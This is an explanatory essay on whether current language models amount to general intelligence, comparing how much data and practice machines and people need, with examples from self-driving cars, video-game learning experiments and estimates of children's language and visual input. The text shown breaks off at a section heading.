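In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego argue that current LLMs are generally intelligent by any reasonable standard. They start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they then remove requirements that no individual person meets, such as being perfect or having mastered every field. They also don't require a machine to work like a brain or be smarter than people.

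Chen and colleagues look for evidence at three levels of difficulty. The first is adequate conversation. In March 2025 another group at the university reported that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they took the actual humans for human. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several subjects. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. Chen and colleagues say that the best LLMs had already met the first two, and that we credit other people with general intelligence on weaker evidence.

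They also respond to the objection that children learn concepts from a few examples while LLMs need vast amounts of data. They answer, as quoted by a reader in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy site Daily Nous, that a difference in learning efficiency needn't mean a difference in intelligence. Someone who takes ten years to become a chess master plays as well as someone who took one year. Johnson reports that they also say industry leaders demand perfect reliability or instant learning because these would be profitable, although speed and efficiency are merely possible outputs of general intelligence.

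The chess example is convincing about skill at chess. But if both players now had to learn Go, most people would bet on the one who mastered chess in only a year, and the word "general" suggests that the ability to learn the next game matters. Chen and colleagues could reply that an LLM can already do so many tasks that it rarely meets a new one. That may be true of exams, but it is harder to believe of workplaces. The example also leaves out retention, since both players remain masters, whereas an LLM loses what it learned in a conversation once the conversation is over.

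Their own definition makes the objection harder to dismiss. Learning a colleague's name, or getting better at a job over six months, is a cognitive task that nearly everyone can do. A system that can do "almost all" such tasks should be able to do these, or its defenders should explain why these are exceptions. So even someone who cares only about performance has a reason to test learning, since it is one of the tasks, but no reason to care how much text the system was trained on beforehand.

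The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, objects to inferring intelligence from behaviour alone. In principle, a big enough lookup table could pass any typed test, and nobody would call the table intelligent. He compares the inference to judging at a glance whether something in a grocery shop grew on a tree. This normally works, but it wouldn't if we knew that many people had spent years making convincing imitation fruit. He thinks that knowing engineers built a system to produce humanlike text should likewise affect what we conclude from its output.

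Maudlin's table shows that good output can't be the definition of intelligence. It is less useful for judging a particular LLM, because a table covering every possible conversation would be larger than the universe. Any table that fits in a data centre has gaps, and a question its builders did not foresee can expose them. How a system works is therefore evidence about how it will do on tasks nobody has tried yet, which also matters to people who judge intelligence by performance.

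Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply to the *Nature* comment along similar lines. They say that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, cite Legg and Hutter in support, and accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the term. As an example of misleading behaviour, they describe a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from those without, and could then do the same with new ones. They don't think this shows that pigeons can reason abstractly.

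Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe a study of how people and LLMs judge the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld a verdict, while the LLMs tended to give confident ratings. Quattrociocchi and colleagues present this as a difference in the process behind similar answers, but the answers also differed. A performance test that included uncertain cases and recorded confidence would detect the difference.

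Some of their other evidence is about the models of early 2026 and may date quickly. They say that LLMs lack persistent goals and struggle with long tasks, and that AI proofs of open problems mostly recombine existing techniques. These claims could be false of a newer model, but that would not settle what AGI should mean.

### Words and predictions

Part of this dispute is about vocabulary. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and argues that the real problem is the question they ask. Aguilera Briones used sources from 2024 and 2025 to check one claim against several families of definition. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. It passed only under the loosest family, which counts performance on whatever tasks the claimant picks. It failed under Levels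 of AGI, the Hendrycks checklist and Chollet's measure, and it could not be judged under the economic definitions without data on jobs. One author did all the scoring, so the details are open to challenge, but no new fact about the systems would make these verdicts agree.

Wording can also shift forecasts by decades. In an expert survey that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047. The even-odds date for the full automation of labour, which sounds similar, was 2116.

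A similar dispute began on 6 September 2026, when Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" about OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Gary Marcus answered that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* agrees that the post looked more like marketing than measurement. But it also criticises Marcus, who had co-written the Hendrycks checklist, for now arguing from a different set of ten requirements, taken from a bet. Forrester considers several of these closer to superintelligence than to AGI.

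Other disagreements would remain even if everyone defined general intelligence the same way. People who stress learning expect broad skill to break down on tasks a system wasn't prepared for, while people who stress performance expect preparation to cover enough tasks that this seldom matters. They therefore make different predictions about which jobs machines can take over and whether machines can improve AI itself.

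### Training once, using it everywhere

*The data black hole at the center of AI* (Patel, June 2026) sets out a three-step economic case for ignoring sample efficiency, though the essay otherwise stresses how inefficiently models learn.

First, a company pays to train a model once and can then use it in billions of sessions. If a person had to read every public repository on GitHub before she could program competently, she would be old by the time she was ready, and could then work on only one project at a time. A model can do all that reading in one training run, and any number of copies can then work at once.

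Second, much of what accountants, analysts and programmers do is common to thousands of workplaces. Developers can hire experts to produce examples of these tasks and train models on them in advance. Patel accepts this, and takes AI companies' rising revenue as a sign that covering common tasks is enormously valuable even without human-like learning.

The training cost per use is the cost of training divided by the number of uses. In an invented example, a company might spend $20 million teaching a model to draft a certain kind of legal filing, which comes to 20 cents each over 100 million filings. If it then spends only $200,000 teaching the model how one laboratory prepares its 2,000 slides, the training costs $100 a slide, and a new technician might have learned the method in an afternoon. Cheaper training would make more of these small tasks worth covering, but someone still has to know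 about a task beforehand to prepare for it.

The third step deals with whatever remains. AI companies plan to automate AI research and then have the automated researchers solve the problem of sample efficiency.

Patel replies to the second step that some jobs produce unfamiliar problems every day. He counts software engineering among them, although people often expect it to be one of the first jobs AI takes over, and would bet that overall demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote. He gives no data on how much of any job is unfamiliar in this sense, and says the answer depends more on the job than on AI. Winning the bet wouldn't prove his point. If AI makes software cheaper, customers may order so much more of it that companies need more engineers, even if each does less of the work.

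A share of unfamiliar problems also has to be quite large before it protects jobs. Suppose an office worker makes a hundred judgements a day and a trained model can handle 95 of them. One person who dealt only with the other five could cover twenty desks. The office would change hugely, even without a machine that learns like a person. But the model has to flag the five cases it can't handle, and the study of news ratings suggests that this has been a weakness. If nobody can tell which five are wrong, someone has to check all hundred, and most of the saving disappears.

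### The first day on the job

A model might be able to do some of the work that nobody can train for in advance if its context were long enough to hold everything that happened at a company over the past year, including every decision, complaint and change of plan. This would be useful, and a developer could fairly sell it as continual learning.

A longer context would not necessarily make the model good at the job. A new employee who received a perfect transcript of her predecessor's year would still have to learn by doing the work, seeing what went wrong and adjusting, until she had skills that are of little use anywhere else. For a model, the equivalent is probably RL on the obscure problems that one particular copy has to deal with. This is a different technical problem from lengthening the context, and seems harder.

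The distinction matters when judging progress from product announcements. The first systems sold as continual learners may have excellent recall but never get past a beginner's level in the skills peculiar to one workplace. If so, they might add only modestly to revenue, and their release would be little evidence of how soon machines could replace experienced staff. But if models can pick up such skills from a long record alone, better recall would provide most of the benefits of experience, and people who think performance is what counts would be right to expect a different outcome.

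### Whether inefficient learners could invent an efficient one

In December 2025 Patel doubted that automated researchers could solve sample efficiency. By June 2026 he treated this as an open question and left his answer for a later essay. He criticised both those who dismiss the idea that AI could speed up AI research and those who assume that such a speedup must produce something godlike.

A search can find something the searcher lacks. Evolution took millions of generations, but it produced children who learn quickly. The plan to use machines that learn badly to discover how to learn well is therefore not circular, but it could be too expensive, since an inefficient researcher may need more experiments than anyone can pay for.

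How many training examples a model needs depends on the research. A model can train a small network, count the examples the network needs to reach a given score, and try again, which is close to the kind of practice that RL rewards. Ideas that help only in very large networks are harder to find this way, because each test is expensive and there are few past successes to train on. Researchers also can't use an automatic score to decide which question is worth asking.

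Hendrycks and colleagues separate this question from their definition of AGI. They use the term "recursive AI" for a system that can do all of AI research and development without human input, and they say it could arrive before or after AGI. On their account, a system might automate AI research while still failing some of the ten tests. If automating research requires human-like learning, models should take over more of the routine experiments while people still supply the new directions. If it doesn't, people's contribution should keep shrinking even while models need as much data as before.

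## How much practice it takes to learn to drive

Driving is one of the few skills for which we can count how much practice both people and machines have had. Governments ask new drivers how long they practised, and companies that build self-driving cars publish how far their cars have driven. The ratio of machine to human practice can be 20 or 17 million, depending on what one counts.

### Hours before the test

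*The data black hole at the center of AI* puts a teenager's practice at about 20 hours, and other writers say 30. Official figures are higher. The British Department for Transport's consultation paper, *Introducing a minimum learning period for learner drivers (category B driving licence)* (2026), cites several studies in which people who had passed the test reported how long they had spent learning. The averages ranged from 37 to 52 hours with an instructor, plus 13 to 20 hours with family and friends, and individuals probably varied a great deal. The insurer Collingwood's page *How Many Hours of Practice Do You Really Need* quotes the British driving agency's average of 45 hours of lessons and 22 of private practice. According to the Department for Transport's *Consultation launched on introducing a Minimum Learning Period*, the government has since taken an average of this kind off its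 campaign website because it is consulting on a minimum. It now tells learners that the number depends on how quickly they learn.

Most US states set a legal minimum for how long teenagers must practise under supervision, usually 40 or 50 hours (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Graduated licensing laws*, 2024). The minimum is 30 hours in Texas and 70 in Maine, while Arkansas and Mississippi have none. Parts of Australasia require as many as 120. Legal minimums don't show how much teenagers actually practise, but together with the British surveys they make 60 hours a reasonable round estimate. This is three times the essayists' figure, but the difference is small compared with the ratios the estimate is used to calculate.

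### Learning after the test

New drivers still have a lot to learn when they pass their test. *Learning to Drive Safely* reports that teenagers' crash rates are low while they drive under supervision and highest right after they get a licence. The rates then fall quickly for about six months and more slowly after that, as in a classic learning curve.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Measuring Changes in Teenage Driver Crash Characteristics* (2011) examined which types of crash become less common after teenagers get their licences. It covered 256,975 crashes in North Carolina, all within three years of the driver being licensed at 16 or 17. Crashes that involved turning left, pulling out of a driveway, running off the road or overcorrecting fell especially fast, while rear-end crashes fell more slowly. The researchers took this pattern as strong evidence of learning, and were surprised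 that teenagers were still learning such simple manoeuvres after a compulsory 12 months of supervised driving.

Other data suggest a flatter curve. A US study that put cameras in teenagers' cars found that a crash or near miss was eight times as likely in the first three months with a licence as in the last three months on a learner's permit, according to the National Institutes of Health's *Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver's license*. But the rate then held steady for the rest of the first year, The Day reports, and the researchers concluded that teenagers learn slowly from driving alone. In *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, drivers who got their licence at 16 had 26.0 crashes per 1,000 drivers in the first two months and 129.7 in the first twelve. That is 13 a month at first and about 10.4 a month afterwards,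 a fall of only about a fifth. These figures are per driver, so if teenagers drove more as the year went on, their risk per mile fell by more than a fifth.

New drivers improve partly for reasons other than skill. Day, Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?*, followed newly qualified drivers and found changes in thrill-seeking and in how they felt about their new status, as well as in skill. Age matters too. In Britain in 2024, 127 drivers aged 17 to 24 were killed or seriously injured per billion miles, against 24 of those aged 56 to 60, but these figures don't separate the effects of youth and inexperience. A New Jersey study by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety partly separates them. People who got their licence later had fewer crashes in the first month than those who got it at 17, but starting later no longer seemed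 to make a difference once drivers had six months' experience.

If a new driver covers 400 miles a month at 30 mph, six months add 80 hours. So reaching the flatter part of the curve takes perhaps 140 hours, more than half of them on her own.

### How far the cars have driven

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026 and was adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Alphabet's chief executive put the total above 300 million in late October, according to the headline of Sina's *Alphabet首席执行官：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超过3亿英里* (2026).

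Tesla's figure is much larger, but it counts miles that customers drove while supervising Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that steers the car. The total was over 8 billion miles by February 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Alphabet’s Waymo Breaches Fresh Milestone*, and 10 billion by the time the LessWrong essay *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026) was published. Both companies also train their systems in a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the results of an action. The essay puts Waymo's simulated driving at billions of miles.

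We know more about how well Waymo's cars drive. Waymo reports that they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for people driving in the same areas, which is 82% fewer. A peer-reviewed study of the first 56 million driverless miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The IIHS, which is independent of Waymo, found 68% fewer crashes, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

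Critics in the same article say that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so much of the difference may come from automatic emergency braking rather than good driving. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars only use urban roads that the company has already mapped. Deaths are also too rare per mile to compare with much confidence. Still, the comparison with a teenager only requires that Waymo's cars drive at least as well as an ordinary adult on the roads they use, and the evidence for that is good.

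Tesla's supervised miles can't show the same thing, because a person takes over when the system makes a mistake. The same problem applies to learner drivers' supervised miles. The National Academies' *Outcomes of Variability in Teen Driving Experience and Exposure* (2025) reports that teenagers on a learner's permit crash about as rarely as adults, but much more often once they start driving without an adult in the car.

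### The ratios

A 16-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has lived through about 93,000 waking hours. We can compare this with the cars by converting their miles to hours, assuming an average speed of 30 mph.

| Miles | Hours at 30 mph | Compared with 16 years awake | Compared with 60 hours of practice | Compared with 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 56 million (the peer-reviewed study) | 1.9 million | 20 times | 31,000 times | 93,000 times |
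| Waymo, 200 million (February 2026) | 6.7 million | 70 times | 110,000 times | 330,000 times |
| Waymo, 300 million (October 2026) | 10 million | 110 times | 170,000 times | 500,000 times |
| Tesla, 10 billion, supervised | 333 million | 3,600 times | 5.6 million times | 17 million times |

*The data black hole at the center of AI* says that even counting all 16 years of life, a teenager has had at least a thousand to ten thousand times less data than Waymo and Tesla needed. That is right for Tesla's mileage, but Waymo's driverless miles amount to only about a hundred times as many hours as a teenager has been awake.

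But miles driven are a poor measure of training. Waymo's driverless miles all came after the system could drive well enough to carry passengers alone, and by 56 million miles it was already causing far fewer serious injuries than people do. Most of the later miles are therefore taxi work, and the system learns very little from driving the same street for the thousandth time. In February 2026, Tesla had about forty times Waymo's mileage but had only just begun to run a few robotaxis in Austin without supervision.

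The driverless total also leaves out other miles, such as those that test drivers covered beforehand and those the system drove in simulation. Three billion simulated miles, for example, would be 100 million hours, or about a thousand times a teenager's waking life. People disagree about whether simulated miles should count. Steven Byrnes, who writes about neuroscience and AI, considered a similar question about AlphaZero, a chess and Go program that trained on 40 million games against itself. He would find it interesting if the program needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could simulate the rest internally, but he would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how it learns. By that reasoning simulated miles count, though they don't if the question is how much real driving a company has to pay for.

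A Waymo car also takes in more information per hour than a teenager does, so the gap in data is wider than the gap in hours. A teenager has two eyes and mostly looks ahead. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls multiple types of sensor indispensable, and these give the company's cars more information per hour than cameras alone would.

The difference in skill probably distorts the comparison most. After 20 hours, a British learner is on average less than halfway to her test, and after the test she is still a much worse driver than her parents, while Waymo's cars have fewer crashes than the average adult. An experienced driver would be a fairer match. Waymo assumes that people drive 850,000 miles in a lifetime. Someone halfway through has driven 425,000 miles, or about 14,000 hours. Waymo's 300 million miles are about 700 times that, far below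 the ratio of 500,000 for the 20-hour learner. In one respect the new ratio still understates the gap, because the experienced driver can also handle an unmapped farm track in the rain.

The machines seem to need roughly a hundred to a thousand times as much experience as a person by the more careful counts, though no single ratio is the correct one. That gap is large but much smaller than the one people usually quote.

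### A childhood, then thirty hours

Byrnes agrees that it's unfair to compare 30 hours of practice with everything Waymo has trained on, since the teenager also has a lifetime of other experience. So he imagines letting any general learning method we know of spend the equivalent of 18 years wandering around virtual worlds, playing Minecraft, watching YouTube and reading books, then giving it 30 hours in real cars with minimal instruction. He says no existing method would then drive as well as a person. If one could, he adds, somebody would already have done it, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing.

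The last step of the argument is the weakest. A company that wants robotaxis can collect driving data directly, so it has little reason to train a system on 18 years of Minecraft first. Nobody has built a driving system this way, but that may only be because nobody has seriously tried. The comparison with a child is also imperfect, because a child starts with whatever evolution has built in.

But some evidence supports Byrnes. Waymo's simulator is derived from Genie 3, which generates many kinds of virtual environments, so general experience already plays a part in training its cars. Waymo still puts its system through billions of simulated miles. This doesn't prove that a better use of the same general experience would fail, but the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks current methods could pass Byrnes's test.

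### Whether the computer in the car is too small

*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* offers another explanation for the mileage. The network that steers has to fit in the car, while the simulator runs in a data centre and can be as big as the company likes. The computer in many of Tesla's cars, Hardware 4, has 16 GB of memory. If each weight takes up 4 bits, or half a byte, that is room for at most 32 billion weights, and fewer once the rest of the software is loaded. A human brain has around 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. If one synapse counts as one weight, the brain is about 4,700 times as large. Larger networks generally need less data to reach the same accuracy, so a company that can't enlarge its network has to train it on more driving.

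Byrnes anticipated this reply and said he disagreed, but didn't give his reasons. One problem with it is that the car's memory limits only the finished network, and the learning can happen elsewhere. Suppose a huge network in a data centre could learn to drive from 30 hours at the wheel. Engineers could let it drive a billion simulated miles and train the small network in the car to copy it. The small network would still need an enormous number of examples, but hardly any would have to come from the road. The car's limited memory may explain why the small network needs so much data, but it doesn't explain why nobody has a large network that can learn to drive in 30 hours.

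A research group could also avoid the memory limit of a car's onboard computer by linking a test vehicle on a closed track to a server. According to the essay, a typical server for a leading language model has about 1,128 GB of memory, 70 times as much as Tesla's computer. If a network large enough to fill that server still needed millions of hours of practice, the size argument would look much weaker. Its defenders could answer that even this network would be fairly small compared with the brain, since a network with as many weights as the brain has synapses would take up 75,000 GB, or about 66 such servers. That answer would rely heavily on the assumption that a synapse is worth one weight, which the essay calls highly uncertain.

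Waymo's cars also carry their driving network on board, and on mapped city streets they have fewer injury crashes than human drivers do. So the limited size of an onboard network evidently doesn't prevent it from driving at least as well as people on those streets. The size limit may still increase the amount of data needed to reach that level, and it may matter more on unfamiliar roads, where a small network has less general knowledge to use.

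In his reply to Byrnes, the essay's author gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing program, EfficientZero V2, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The larger version would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current hardware. EfficientZero V2 learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human benchmark on 15. On Private Eye, it scored 100 points, compared with a human benchmark of about 70,000. It does badly at games where rewards are rare and a player has to explore. That gives reason to doubt how well it would learn to drive, because the most important events in driving, such as a child running into the road, hardly ever happen.

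Two years of nonstop practice is about 17,500 hours, almost 600 times what Byrnes allows but less than a fifth of a teenager's waking life. The author is therefore betting on a different experiment, in which the machine gets much more driving practice but no childhood experience. He also accepts that a few ideas are still missing before a machine could learn to drive the way a person does, including how to train a world model whose knowledge carries over to new situations. He and Byrnes mainly disagree about how different those ideas will be from today's methods and how much computing they will require.

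### Driving somewhere new

A person who has learned to drive in one country can usually drive in another. In Britain, for example, a new resident with a foreign licence may drive for up to 12 months before she has to exchange it or take a British test, even if she learned on the other side of the road.

Before Waymo's cars carry passengers on their own in a new city, people drive them around to map the streets, and specialists then test the system. The company plans to reach Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028, but it now expands quickly within the United States. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes additions in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area, all within a week. That is too fast for Waymo to be teaching the system to drive from scratch each time.

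The safety figures also held steady as the fleet grew. Waymo (2026) reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 220 million miles through the end of March, including Atlanta for the first time, and the figure was still 82% at 271 million miles. But an overall figure can hide poor early results in a new city. If 5 million of those 271 million miles came from a city where the cars did no better than people, and the rest had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the overall reduction would still be 81%.

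A better measure of transfer would be the hours of local driving a system needs before it does as well in a new city as in its old ones. If a system trained for millions of hours needed only a few hundred more for a country that drives on the left, the millions could reasonably be compared to a person's childhood and the few hundred to driving lessons. The maps would complicate this measure because they give the car the locations of lanes and junctions before its first trip alone. In Chollet's terms, this is knowledge that the developer has to supply again for every city, whereas a tourist in a hired car can set off without it.

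## How much of the gap comes from what people already know

Some writers think prior knowledge explains most of the gap between people and machines. The tourist in the hired car, for example, has spent decades learning how roads, weather and other people behave. In these writers' view, people only seem to learn from little data, because they come to a new task with a brain shaped by evolution and years of experience. They therefore consider it unfair to compare people with a network that starts with random weights. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* argues that a teenager learning to drive is only being fine-tuned, after about two decades of pretraining.

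Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the number of observations a learner needs. Suppose a hidden rule is one of 1,048,576 equally likely candidates and each observation rules out half of those that remain. A learner who knows nothing else needs 20 observations to find the rule. One who already knows that only eight of the candidates are plausible needs three, though both learn in the same way. However, she will never find the rule if it isn't among those eight.

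### A game with the clues removed

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much people depend on what they already know. In its original platform game, a figure climbs ladders, fetches a key and reaches a door while avoiding spikes and a pink monster. The only instruction was to finish quickly using the arrow keys. Other versions hid or scrambled particular clues but kept the same underlying structure and shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version.

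| Version | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as a coin for the monster and spikes for the key | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Background textures that hide where the figure can stand or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
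| Normal-looking ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Screen turned by 90 degrees, so that things fall sideways | About 3 | More than in the original |
| Arrow keys reversed | About 3 | More than in the original |
| All the visual clues about objects hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were shown as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. In the hardest version, players moved almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Many players said they could finish only by memorising the game. If the 20-minute average leaves out those who quit, it understates the difficulty.

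The full game was too hard for the RL programs of the time, so Dubey and colleagues used a smaller game to test an agent that earned extra reward for exploring. The agent did about equally well without the visual clues to what things were, which blocks were objects and where it could stand, presumably because it had never used them. But it needed nearly twice as many moves when things that worked alike no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors across the whole screen and so has a built-in prior that similar-looking things are similar.

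The experiment shows that visual knowledge can make an elevenfold difference to how fast people finish a game, but the gap between people and the agent was much larger. In a pilot with a small game, 40 people needed about 3,000 inputs and the agent needed about 4 million. With unfamiliar textures, another 40 people needed about 6,500 inputs, while the agent still needed about 4 million. Removing the familiar pictures therefore reduced the gap from about 1,300 times as many inputs to about 600 times.

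For the hardest version of the full game, Dubey and colleagues report playing time in minutes, not the number of inputs. At the pilot's rate of about 3,000 inputs a minute, 20 minutes would be 60,000 inputs. That is still far below 4 million, and the RL programs couldn't finish this game. But the players still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves the figure left, and that games have goals. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they struggled badly to play it themselves, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times. No experiment can remove everything an adult knows, so this one can't show how fast a person with no prior knowledge would learn.

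Prior knowledge can also mislead people. Another small game had a robot, a princess and hidden rewards. All 30 human players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### A program that starts with the right ideas

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) gave prior knowledge to a machine instead of taking it away from people. For comparison, 300 people each played some of the same 90 simple video games, with 20 players per game. Every object was a plain block of one colour, and the colours varied between players so that they carried no meaning. People still typically learned a game within a few minutes, or several hundred moves. Hiding what objects are is evidently not enough to make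 people learn slowly if they can still see where the objects are and which ones are alike.

The researchers' program, EMPA, starts out assuming that the world contains objects, that some of these move by themselves or chase others, and that things happen when two objects touch. It then repeats a cycle:

1. It looks for the set of rules that best explains what it has seen so far, such as "touching a red block destroys the player".
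2. It looks for kinds of object that it has never seen touch, and makes plans to bring them together.
3. It simulates possible moves under its current rules and picks a promising sequence, breaking distant goals into smaller ones.

The first step uses Bayes' rule:

p(θ | observations) ∝ p(observations | θ) · p(θ)

Here θ is a candidate set of rules. The formula makes a candidate more probable the better it predicts what the program observed. EMPA treats all candidates as equally likely at the start, so its prior knowledge lies in which candidates it can consider. Games with ten kinds of object have over 3.6 × 10³⁷ candidates, but 125 observations that each ruled out half of those remaining would be enough to find the right one.

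Tsividis and colleagues scored each learner by multiplying the share of levels it completed by the number of levels it completed per step. A learner that finishes all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 0.005 = 0.005. A learner that finishes only one level in that time scores 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002, which is 25 times lower.

EMPA's score was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and it beat them on about two thirds. DDQN, a standard deep RL program, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key. EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while DDQN took 250,000 steps to solve two and had not solved the others after a million.

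These results show that the right starting assumptions can make learning more efficient by a factor of a thousand or more. But EMPA was given a list of objects and their positions, whereas a person has to pick them out of an image. It also wrote its candidate rules in a subset of the language in which the games were programmed, so the right rules were certain to be among its candidates, as they were for the learner with eight plausible rules. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether their approach would work where the world fits the program's assumptions less well.

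EMPA learned quickly partly because of its assumptions about the world and partly because of how it used them to decide what to try next. When the researchers replaced its exploration method with random moves, it failed badly at many games, and removing parts of its planning had similar effects. Chollet would count only the assumptions as a head start.

A reader of the LessWrong essay cited the EMPA paper in support of it, and another reader fairly objected that the program isn't a deep learning system. The experiment shows how fast one program can learn with built-in knowledge, but it doesn't show that a neural network with the same knowledge would learn as fast. Tsividis and colleagues also leave open where people's assumptions come from, and whether a machine could acquire them from experience or engineers would do better to build them in.

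### Two hundred million words

Language models invite the same argument on a much larger scale. *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, this comes to about 200 million words. The essay puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. If we treat a word as one token, the ratios are:

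20 trillion / 200 million = 100,000

200 trillion / 200 million = 1,000,000

The estimate of 200 million words for a person is roughly right. *Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences* (2018) cites 6.5 million words a year for a typical working-class American child, or 117 million by the age of 18, with large differences between children. *A pipeline for stochastic and controlled generation of realistic language input* (2025) equates 5 million words with up to a year of a child's input, which would give about 90 million by the same age. Using either estimate instead of 200 million would roughly double the ratio of training data to human input. The amount of training data is less certain, because companies don't always disclose it. For openly available models, the LessWrong essay lists 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 and 40 trillion for Llama 4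 Scout, which are 75,000 and 200,000 times a person's 200 million words.

However, a person who has encountered 200 million words has usually mastered one or two languages and a few subjects, while a model trained on 20 trillion tokens can answer questions about tax law in dozens of languages. It would be more informative to train a model on only as many words as a child gets and see what it learns. The BabyLM Challenge is a contest that does this with about 100 million words, which its organisers take as a 13-year-old's total. According to the 2025 paper, the best models trained on child-sized amounts of text come close to people's command of grammar. If so, most of the trillions of tokens aren't needed for learning grammar and instead supply knowledge and other skills.

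*The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* (2024) reports that even the best BabyLM entries failed to produce and understand simple questions, which children manage by the age of two. The contest also limited the amount of text but let models go through it any number of times. A model that goes through 100 million words ten times has processed a billion, whereas a child hears most sentences once.

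### What the senses add

Children learn language from more than words. *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* (2025) summarises the critics' view that they learn it with the help of innate biases and by acting and talking with other people, who respond at once. Before a child hears the word "zebra", she has spent years learning about animals, stripes and horses, so she only has to attach the word to something she can already recognise. A model trained only on text has to learn what a zebra is from the words that appear around "zebra".

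A child may have received more data than an LLM if we count what comes in through the eyes. The AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about 57 times as much visual data as there is in the text used to train a large model. The LessWrong essay corrects several of his numbers. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest that each fibre of the optic nerve carries about 10 bits a second, an eighth of what LeCun assumed. With a million fibres per eye, and only 20% added for the second eye because both see nearly the same scene, a child receives 12 million bits a second. Over 200 million waking seconds, she would have received 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by the age of 12. The essay estimates that 40 trillion tokens of text contain about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, so the child would still have received 15 times as much.

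Patel instead puts all of a person's sensory input up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. If the figure is 100 billion, a model trained on 20 trillion tokens has had 200 times as much data as the person.

The two estimates differ in how much of what we see they count as new. Patel's 100 billion tokens, spread over 18 years of waking life, come to about 260 a second. The LessWrong essay's 12 million bits a second come to 3 million tokens a second at its own rate of 4 bits per token. At that rate, a child who stares at the ceiling for a minute takes in the equivalent of 180 million tokens, nearly as much as all the words she will hear and read by adulthood. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on how networks differ from brains, therefore calls the raw bitrate meaningless and says an image usually amounts to a few hundred or thousand tokens. The LessWrong essay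 notes that its figure doesn't allow for repetition over longer periods. Patel's count is rough too, but it is probably closer to what a learner can use.

Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that over 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual. If so, a child born blind would have received less than 2.4 × 10¹³ bits by age 12, under a sixth of what the LessWrong essay attributes to the text. Yet Byrnes says that people born blind, and even deafblind people, are basically as intelligent as everyone else. Patel makes the same point and adds that deaf people who rely on sign language and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words.

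Neither of them cites a study. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* partly disagrees with them, saying that deaf and blind people often have normal fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about new problems) but do much worse on language tasks. Even so, the volume of visual data can't be what makes people intelligent. Other kinds of experience could still matter a great deal. A blind child handles objects, moves around, and finds out what happens when she drops a cup, and none of this involves much data.

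### What a genome can hold

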